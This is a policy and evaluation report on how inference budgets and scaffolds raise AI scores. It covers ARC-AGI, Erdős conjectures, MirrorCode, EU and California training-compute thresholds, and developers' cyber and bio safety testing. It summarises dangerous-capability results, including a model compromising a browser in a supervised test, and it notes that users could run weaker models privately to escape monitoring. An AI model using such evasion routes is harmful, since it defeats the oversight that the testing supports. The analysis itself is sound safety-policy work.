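OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised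 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens the model wrote to a sixth.

Extra compute can't explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the better runs used less of it. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. A tester who had only raised the reasoning effort on the Standard harness would have gained eight points between "high" and "max" and might have concluded that the model was approaching its limit. Scores typically do level off as reasoning time increases,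 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Higher reasoning effort also lowered the total cost of the Standard runs from almost $50,000 with no reasoning to $26,000 at the maximum. A model that reasons more before each move probably needs fewer moves, and each move uses tokens.

Which score counts as ordinary depends on the purpose. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use both memory settings, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what its customers have. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs support OpenAI's explanation. For a test of risk, the relevant configuration is the one users can get, and they could use these memory settings from the first day. METR found no such gap between commercial scaffolds and its own on software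 tasks, so most simple scaffolds may not lower scores this much.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in its own coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has published an unusually complete account of what extra spending bought. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof.

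Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models resolved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once. The table gives the results by problem number.

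| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI ran the attempts itself on a version of Astra that the public could not yet use, and published the results on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. The results show how much more a tester can find by spending about eleven times as much, but not that a member of the public overtook the testers.

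The cost per solution rose from roughly $10,000 to about $67,000. The benchmark run found two solutions for roughly $20,000, and the next $200,000 added three more. Much of the extra money went on failed attempts. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. But it tried each one only about three times, and that many failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, so some of these conjectures may also be within Astra's reach.

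A pricing mistake allows a comparison of two budgets within the benchmark run. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In that run, Astra also disproved conjecture 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result because it exceeded the limit. The run therefore had two solutions within $300 and three within about $550. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra paced its work by a meter that overstated how much money was left.

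The agent's elaborate scaffold may have contributed little. The agent could delegate work to helper agents, store notes and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, neither this agent design nor the library of papers improved on a basic ReAct loop. The need for a formal proof probably lowered the score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean.

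Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. That count includes solutions from any source, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, so it does not measure what Astra can do with a larger budget.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Most coding benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to find out what happens with a looser limit. Rein (2026) announced MirrorCode's preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June. In each task, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version, but about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end. The scaffold is a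 simple ReAct loop with compaction, so the benchmark depends on long runs rather than elaborate software.

The first evaluation allowed up to 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost about $12,000 to $102,000 at $150 an hour. The model cost at most about 2% as much. A test with a $10 limit would have stopped the model after 4% of the $251 and recorded a failure.

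One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model still failed on the most complex tasks. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%. The programs they had to rebuild are open source, so models may have memorised the original code in training. However, models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Epoch AI therefore thinks memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out some effect.

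Joel Becker of METR thinks tight budgets hide capability on many benchmarks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, he argues that testers should give models "adequate labor", meaning they should let a model use tokens until its score stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would for the same task.

His main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research problems in machine learning. He and his colleagues expected scores to level off quickly, because the models seemed far too weak for the work. But scores kept rising as they collected more attempts. A single attempt's score usually levels off with time, but on most RE-Bench tasks the agent can see its score as it works, so a simple scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best.

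The other examples are more speculative:

- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate published research, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.
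- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

Becker hasn't shown that more labour would close these gaps. On PostTrainBench, longer runs may score higher because better agents find more useful things to do. Those agents also stopped on their own, so a larger budget would have no effect unless the scaffold made them continue. A reader commented on the post that picking the best of many attempts gives logarithmic returns at best, and Becker acknowledges that METR doesn't yet know which tasks benefit from more tokens. But he has good reason to say that a low score at a few dollars per task is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a human's budget.

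### Failures that nobody announces

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can calculate the success rate behind a record or its true cost. In Epoch AI's results, the proof of conjecture 571 would have seemed to cost $617 if someone had announced it alone, but the project that produced it spent over $220,000 for five solutions.

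OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra before releasing the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many there were or what they cost. The results also prompted people to ask more of older models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both already in public use, had since proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing that a proof exists is a useful hint, so this may overstate what the models would have found without it. But it suggests that a released model can have an ability that nobody notices until someone asks the right question, even if using it takes no unusual budget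 or scaffold.

Selective reporting is less of a problem for the ARC-AGI records, because ARC Prize checked the scores on unpublished puzzles. But we still don't know how many people tried to improve the same models and failed. Land, unusually, described what did not work. He found that repeated refinement made his candidates too similar and lowered the score, although Poetiq set its record with a refinement loop. A method can apparently help one system and hurt another, so a published success is a poor guide to what the next team will achieve with the same money.

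The records also come from tasks where the model can easily get feedback. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles include worked examples, the games respond to every move, Lean checks proofs, and MirrorCode lets the model compare its program with the original. ARC Prize notes that each refinement system it has seen is specific to one domain, and that even a general method would need a checker or an environment that provides feedback. Building either takes specialised and fairly expensive work. ARC-AGI may especially favour current models because they seem to have seen a lot of similar material in training. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour code without being told it.

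Hacking gives equally clear feedback, so the ARC-AGI and Lean results are a reasonable warning about it. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, where the only reliable way to check a model's instructions is through slow and difficult laboratory work.

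## Training-compute thresholds and the exchange rate with inference compute

The EU and California both identify powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A model's legal classification therefore doesn't change when a user runs it with more inference compute.

### Why laws use training compute

Models have tended to gain capabilities fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data. Ord explains that this made training compute a useful stand-in for capability. A training-compute threshold lets regulators focus on a handful of models and leave the rest of the industry alone.

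A developer can also estimate the figure before there is a finished model to test. In guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximate formula for some large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. By this formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. A capability test doesn't produce a single number like this, because the score depends on the budget and the scaffold.

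Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must then assess and mitigate the risks, though it can contest the presumption. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

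California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*). According to the law firm ZwillGen, these companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

### Whether users' inference counts

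Users' inference compute does not appear to count towards either threshold. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Users do not modify a model by running it for longer. In the EU, a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act refers to compute that enhances a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", which excludes compute that users spend later. Neither definition explicitly mentions users' inference, so this is an interpretation of the texts.

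In the EU, some of a developer's own inference counts toward the training-compute threshold. If a developer uses a model to write training data and keeps that data private, the European Commission wants the compute included, even for text the developer discards. The same compute doesn't count when the model writes the text for a customer. Evaluations don't count either, so a developer can test a model with a very large amount of inference compute without bringing it closer to the threshold.

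Adding users' inference to the total would not solve the problem, because the total would then measure how much people use a model, when what matters is how much compute it can use on one task. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a run of 50 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations. Half a million such runs would equal the training compute, so one long and dangerous run would barely change the total. But the combined inference of all users often exceeds the training compute, so a popular model that only answers short questions could cross the threshold.

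### Ord's argument

Ord argues that extra inference compute can substitute for training compute. If so, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it when given enough inference compute. Users add this compute after release, when the developer has already calculated the training compute, so the model's legal status doesn't change. People then have a capability that the threshold was meant to bring under the law.

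In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is below both legal thresholds, uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27, which is above both. If an ordinary request costs one cent, multiplying its compute by 10,000 brings the cost to $100. Few people would pay that much more for every task, but Ord thinks they might for a few important ones.

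Ord claims that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability, but he doesn't want to abandon the thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from inference, and he expects the most capable models to be ones that used a lot of compute in training. He also accepts that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of compute can pass, and that raising that plateau takes substantial research and engineering.

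### Measuring the exchange

How realistic the example is depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a unit for such comparisons. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using some technique. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

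Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from other researchers' published results. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Some of these techniques don't need extra inference. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine gave a gain of more than 20 on several benchmarks, for about 0.1% of the original training compute. SB 53 would count that fine-tuning towards its threshold, but it hardly changes the total. The amount of compute an improvement adds can therefore be a poor guide to its effect.

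One of their examples, DeepMind's programming-contest system AlphaCode, shows how to convert between the two kinds of compute. AlphaCode writes many candidate programs, filters them using the example tests in the problem, and submits ten. A version with about 300 million parameters did better with a million candidates than a version with about 9 billion parameters did with a thousand, although the larger version had taken roughly 100 times as much compute to train. So 1,000 times as many candidates replaced at least 100 times as much training. That is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference for at least two of training, or at most 1.5 for each order of training.

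The answer changes if we compare total inference compute instead of the number of candidates. The smaller version used about a thirtieth as much compute per candidate, so its million candidates took about 33 times as much compute as the larger version's thousand. A company deciding which version to train and run would care about the factor of 33. Someone who wants to know what a released model could do beyond its tests should use the factor of 1,000, because it compares the same model at larger and smaller amounts of inference compute.

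A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. More training tends to improve a model at many tasks, while generating a million programs helps only with programming. Estimates can be unreliable even for one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for a combination of fine-tuning and voting on a mathematics benchmark when they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They acknowledge that some of their estimates seem implausibly high.

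### How much inference replaces how much training

Villalobos and Atkinson studied the tradeoff between training and inference compute for several techniques, including repeated sampling and the tree search used by game-playing programs. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could reduce training compute by about one order of magnitude by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts, they expected that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

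Inference compute can replace the most training compute when answers are easy to check and failed attempts have little consequence. One estimate is that, in such cases, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute might replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. The evidence for this came only from programming and formal mathematics, though hacking may be another case. The largest figures were given with little confidence because they came from extending a curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, repeated sampling eventually stopped improving results.

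These estimates date from 2023 and compare models with GPT-4 as people ordinarily used it then. Many current models reason at length by default, so they may already have used up part of the available gain. Better scaffolds increase the available gain, because they let models use much longer runs than were practical in 2023.

### A check against published scores

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against published benchmark results in a fellowship project at MIRI. MIRI has a direct interest in the result because it proposes an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. If extra inference compute could make a model trained at that limit perform like one trained with 10^27, the prohibition would achieve much less than intended.

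Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. In his worked example, models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA, using 111,300 tokens for the whole test. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

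He gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute. But 1.6 million tokens is 14.4 times 111,300 tokens, which is only 1.16 orders of magnitude. At a rate of 1.4, the models with less training would have needed about 2.8 million tokens. Both 1.16 and 1.4 are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

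The true rate could differ noticeably from either figure because each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute. Two models from the groups in the example could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so for the same 14.4-fold increase in tokens, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a larger model usually takes more compute to produce each token.

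The table compares these estimates with Ord's example.

| Estimate | Training compute replaced | Increase in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Davidson and colleagues, AlphaCode | over 100 times | 1,000 times |
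| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | about 10 times | 14 times |
| Ord's example | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Ord assumes that it takes 1.33 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, close to what Ruiloba Portilla found. They mainly disagree about how far the exchange can continue. Ord's example extends it over three orders of magnitude of training compute, while the GPQA comparison covers only one. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the exchange works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

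Two of Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that inference compute can substitute for training compute only over a short range. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models released in each half-year he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If a model trained with 10^24 operations levels off well below the performance of one trained with 10^27, no amount of inference compute will close the gap. He concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for the jump in capability that inference can produce.

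How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to pick out the most capable models, it helps that models with more training stay ahead when all of them use more inference compute. That lead is irrelevant if the threshold is meant to catch any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. A smaller model that becomes able to plan a serious cyberattack at 14 times its usual inference budget is just as dangerous whether or not a larger model could plan a better one.

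### Two models released on the same day

Models trained with more compute are often newer, so part of their advantage may come from better data and methods. Ruiloba Portilla therefore also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 4.9 × 10^24 for the larger, about nine times as many.

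The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens varied by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can make good use of extra reasoning on tasks within its ability, while harder tasks need more training. If this holds generally, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute in the difficult tasks that matter most for risk.

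The evidence for this is thin. He calculated the gains from two settings, low and high reasoning effort, and two points can't show where either model's performance would level off. They also don't show what the smaller model could do with a thousand attempts and a reliable checker.

Ord's scenario is less likely to matter for this pair of models. Both are free to download, and the larger one uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters per token, so someone who wants better results would usually switch to it before spending 14 times as much on the smaller one. The scenario is more likely to matter when the larger models are available only through a company that monitors their use. A person with something to hide might then prefer to spend heavily on a weaker model that they can run privately.

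Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with about half the compute of the EU threshold. A tenfold gain from inference compute would make it perform like a model trained with about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, which is well above that threshold but below California's. At the GPQA rate, this gain would take about 14 times the usual number of tokens. If a task normally used a million tokens at $10 per million, the cost would rise from $10 to about $140. Ord's factor of 10,000 would raise it to $100,000. Far more people could therefore afford the smaller gain, and the evidence for it is much better.

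### How far the data can settle the dispute

The broader comparison can't separate the effect of training compute from the effect of age. If the models with more training compute were also newer, the older models would need extra tokens to make up for outdated methods as well as smaller training runs. Replacing training compute alone would then take fewer tokens than the comparison suggests, and inference would be a better substitute than it appears. Many of the training compute figures are also outside estimates, because most companies don't publish them.

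The plateaus are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Each curve joins the average scores of different models, so it doesn't show how one model's score changes as its budget grows. If the models that write the most tokens are inefficient, the curve can flatten or fall even though every model on it would gain from a larger budget. Curves can also flatten because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has almost no room to improve its score.

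The tests in the main comparison were mostly short questions in science and mathematics. If the models answered each GPQA Diamond question once, 1.6 million tokens is about 8,100 per question, whereas AISI's strongest agents were still making progress on one simulated attack at 100 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the most tokens a model could usefully spend tended to rise over time. A plateau at a few thousand tokens per question is therefore weak evidence of where performance on a long agent task levels off.

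He also left out repeated sampling with a way to filter the results, which he says deserves further study. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this method to allow the largest trade of inference compute for training compute, and it suits hacking. So the results weaken Ord's extreme example for short questions, but they don't rule it out for the tasks where it would be most worrying. Nobody has shown a model trained with 10^24 operations matching one trained with 10^27 across a broad range of work. The best-supported estimate is a gain of about one order of magnitude, which is enough for a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations to perform like one trained above the EU threshold.

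### What regulators could change

Lowering the thresholds would be the simplest way to allow for this gain. A regulator worried about models that perform like one trained with 10^25 operations could set the limit at 10^24. The law would then cover many more models, most of them harmless, and political pressure in the EU has mostly been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the limit to 10^26 would remove the automatic presumption from models one order of magnitude below it, and inference compute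 seems able to close a gap of about that size.

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models given extra training to make good use of inference. This would have targeted the problem more directly when few models had such training. Now that this training is common, the lower threshold would apply to most new models of any size and would complicate the law for little benefit.

He also proposes relying more on tests of capability with large inference budgets. EU law already allows this. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to Ord, SB 53 has no such route. Its drafters did foresee part of the problem, since the text, as reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), states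 that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

Designating models by capability works only if someone has tested them with enough inference compute to reveal that capability. Such testing is least likely for models below the training-compute threshold, whose developers don't have the same duty to look for systemic risks. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, but a low figure is weak evidence of what a model can do when someone uses 10 or 100 times the usual amount of inference compute.

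## What developers test before release, and when they must test again

Developers can test what a model does with a large amount of inference compute before they release it. The best public evidence of how much they do this is the safety reports, or system cards, that they publish with new models. These reports are selective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, contains only a summary of an internal report on safeguards, because some details could help attackers. Developers may therefore have run tests that don't appear in their system cards.

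### When a high-budget mode gets its own tests

GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses extra parallel compute on each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra compute could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 1.35 points, and switching GPT-5.5 to its high-budget mode, Pro, added about five times as much. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate any jump of 30% between models, measured in percentage points. Pro's rise of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 is far below that limit, but it is a relative increase of 27%, which would be close to the limit if OpenAI measured jumps that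 way.

Another test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that once OpenAI excluded refusals, but Pro scored 81.67%, or 49 correct answers to the experts' 48. A difference of one question could easily be chance, and it had no practical effect because OpenAI was already applying its High-level biological safeguards to GPT-5.5. But a company that relied on the ordinary model's score to classify a model as below a threshold could miss a gain of this kind.

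Meta published a separate safety report for Contemplating mode, the high-budget mode of its model Muse Spark. When Meta announced the model, it said the mode uses several agents reasoning in parallel, compared it with Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro modes, and claimed significant improvements on hard tasks. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) covers a selection of the tests Meta had run on the ordinary model.

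Meta tested the mode with the settings its users get, which they cannot change. For a single request, this is better than testing the ordinary model as a proxy, because the test uses the same compute budget as a user's request. The test doesn't cover a user who sends the same request 50 times and picks the best answer.

Contemplating scored higher than ordinary Muse Spark on six of seven tests of dangerous knowledge, by 1.3 to 6.4 points, and 2.4 points lower on the seventh. The largest gain was on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Meta had already concluded that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from the ordinary model without safeguards. It reached the same conclusion for Contemplating and kept the same safeguards.

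Meta did not repeat its tests of the model as a hacking agent, for two reasons. Contemplating was available only as a chat service, without the tools an agent needs to carry out an attack. Meta had also tested the ordinary model with such tools for its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and found that it fell short of high risk. This argument is reasonable when applied to the chat service, though a person could still carry out the attack steps that the model suggests.

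The other reason is weaker. Meta judged that Contemplating's scaffold would not meaningfully improve the model's attacks "for a given token budget". But Meta also says the mode needs substantially more inference compute, so comparing the two modes at the same token budget leaves out the main advantage of the high-budget mode. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark in one attempt, compared with 93.0% for Opus 4.6. That gap makes Meta's conclusion more plausible, but it doesn't show how much Contemplating would have gained with tools and its full budget.

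Both companies decided which tests to run by predicting where extra compute would matter. The biochemistry result shows why such predictions are worth checking on at least a few tests. OpenAI could measure how well GPT-5.5 stood in for Pro only because it tested both.

### How much compute the dangerous-capability tests allow

OpenAI describes limits on the number of attempts for most of the cyber tests in the GPT-5.5 card. AISI, which also tested the model before release, limited the number of tokens.

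| Test of GPT-5.5 | Limit | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 16 attempts per challenge | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 3 attempts per challenge | Average success of a single attempt |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 16 attempts per range | At least one success |
| AISI's single-skill cyber tasks | 50 million tokens per attempt | Success in one attempt, and in at least one of five |
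| AISI's cyber ranges | 100 million tokens per attempt | Completed attacks in ten attempts |

OpenAI did not run the hacking challenges on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. It did run CVE-Bench on Pro, and both Pro and GPT-5.5 scored slightly above earlier models. OpenAI scored single attempts on CVE-Bench to measure consistency. An attacker who needs many attempts pays more and is more likely to trigger an alarm. Scoring single attempts makes sense for attacks on a live website, but less sense for attacks that the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software.

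GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges and failed all 16 attempts at the other. If those attempts were independent, its success rate on that range could still be as high as 17%. A single success is also noisy. GPT-5.4 failed one range that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, which may have been bad luck.

OpenAI used a more open-ended test called VulnLMP to check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level. The model searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for several days per run, following many lines of investigation in parallel. An automatic checker tested whether its attacks worked. The model found some promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was the model's judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, rather than how widely it searched. If so, running more searches in parallel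 would help less than it does on tasks where every attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. But OpenAI describes the budget only as "high" and gives no token count or cost, so outsiders can't compare it with AISI's limits or with what an attacker could afford.

The OpenAI test that supported Astra's Critical classification also used a lot of compute. Astra worked in Codex at Ultra, the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours. With a one-day limit, OpenAI would have recorded the browser test as a failure.

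A larger budget can't undo a success like this, but it can turn a failure into a success. Both OpenAI cards include the standard caveat that their results are a lower bound and that longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability. This is accurate, but a company needs some idea of the most a model could do before classing it as below a threshold. AISI reported that GPT-5.5's performance was still rising at the limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

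Such limits matter more to Astra's classification in AI self-improvement, because OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold there. One of the tests, PostTrainBench Lite, gives the agent five hours to improve a small language model, half the time the original benchmark allows. Another, MLE-Bench Revised, uses machine-learning competitions. OpenAI produced a set of strong solutions with a scaffold that spends extra inference compute, then ranked solutions produced without this scaffold against them. This ranking helps keep the benchmark difficult, but the score doesn't show what Astra could achieve with the stronger scaffold. On a test using real bugs from OpenAI's own research, Astra scored 78.05%, which is also below the company's threshold.

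Tests of biological knowledge use much less compute. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it added to the Astra card on 22 September, include four tests for the High level. Three score a single answer to each question, and the fourth scores the consensus of 32 answers. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the fourth, below the threshold of 80%. Small compute budgets may be enough for such questions, since gains from voting and scores on HealthBench level off early. But GPT-5.5 Pro's biochemistry score is a reason to check this for each test.

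### Comparing models that used different budgets

Companies often judge a new model by comparing it with one they have already released. This works badly when the two use different amounts of compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, OpenAI's Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that testers plot performance against compute, and that companies update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use at high compute budgets.

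OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol show that a single score can hide how many tokens a model used to reach it. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when the two used similar numbers of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% compared with 22.1%, by using substantially more tokens. On another test, SEC-bench Pro, the models were about equal at similar token counts, and GPT-5.6 Sol again reached a higher maximum by using more.

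The best scores don't show how GPT-6 Sol would perform with as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol used. It might keep its lead on ExploitGym and pass 30.3%, or it might level off. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber tests overall, and placed GPT-6 Sol below the Critical level. The full set of results supports that conclusion, including GPT-6 Sol's score of 5.5% on recently disclosed flaws, where Astra scored 31.5%. But the comparison would be stronger if both models had been tested up to the same number of tokens.

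The number of attempts can distort a comparison in the same way. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt, while GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in five attempts on 71.4% of tasks. Comparing these two figures would rank the older model higher. When both models had the same number of attempts, GPT-5.5 led by 14 percentage points with one attempt and 19 with five, though the margins of error were wide.

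Unequal budgets matter less when the higher-scoring model used less compute. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out, without the source code, how a program functions, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% and used about four times as many output tokens. An equal budget would not have narrowed Astra's lead, and could have widened it only slightly because Astra had already solved almost every challenge.

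### Why outside testers often can't use large budgets

Outside testers could check a company's choices, but many lack the time or access to run long tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers now get days with a new model when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they finish.

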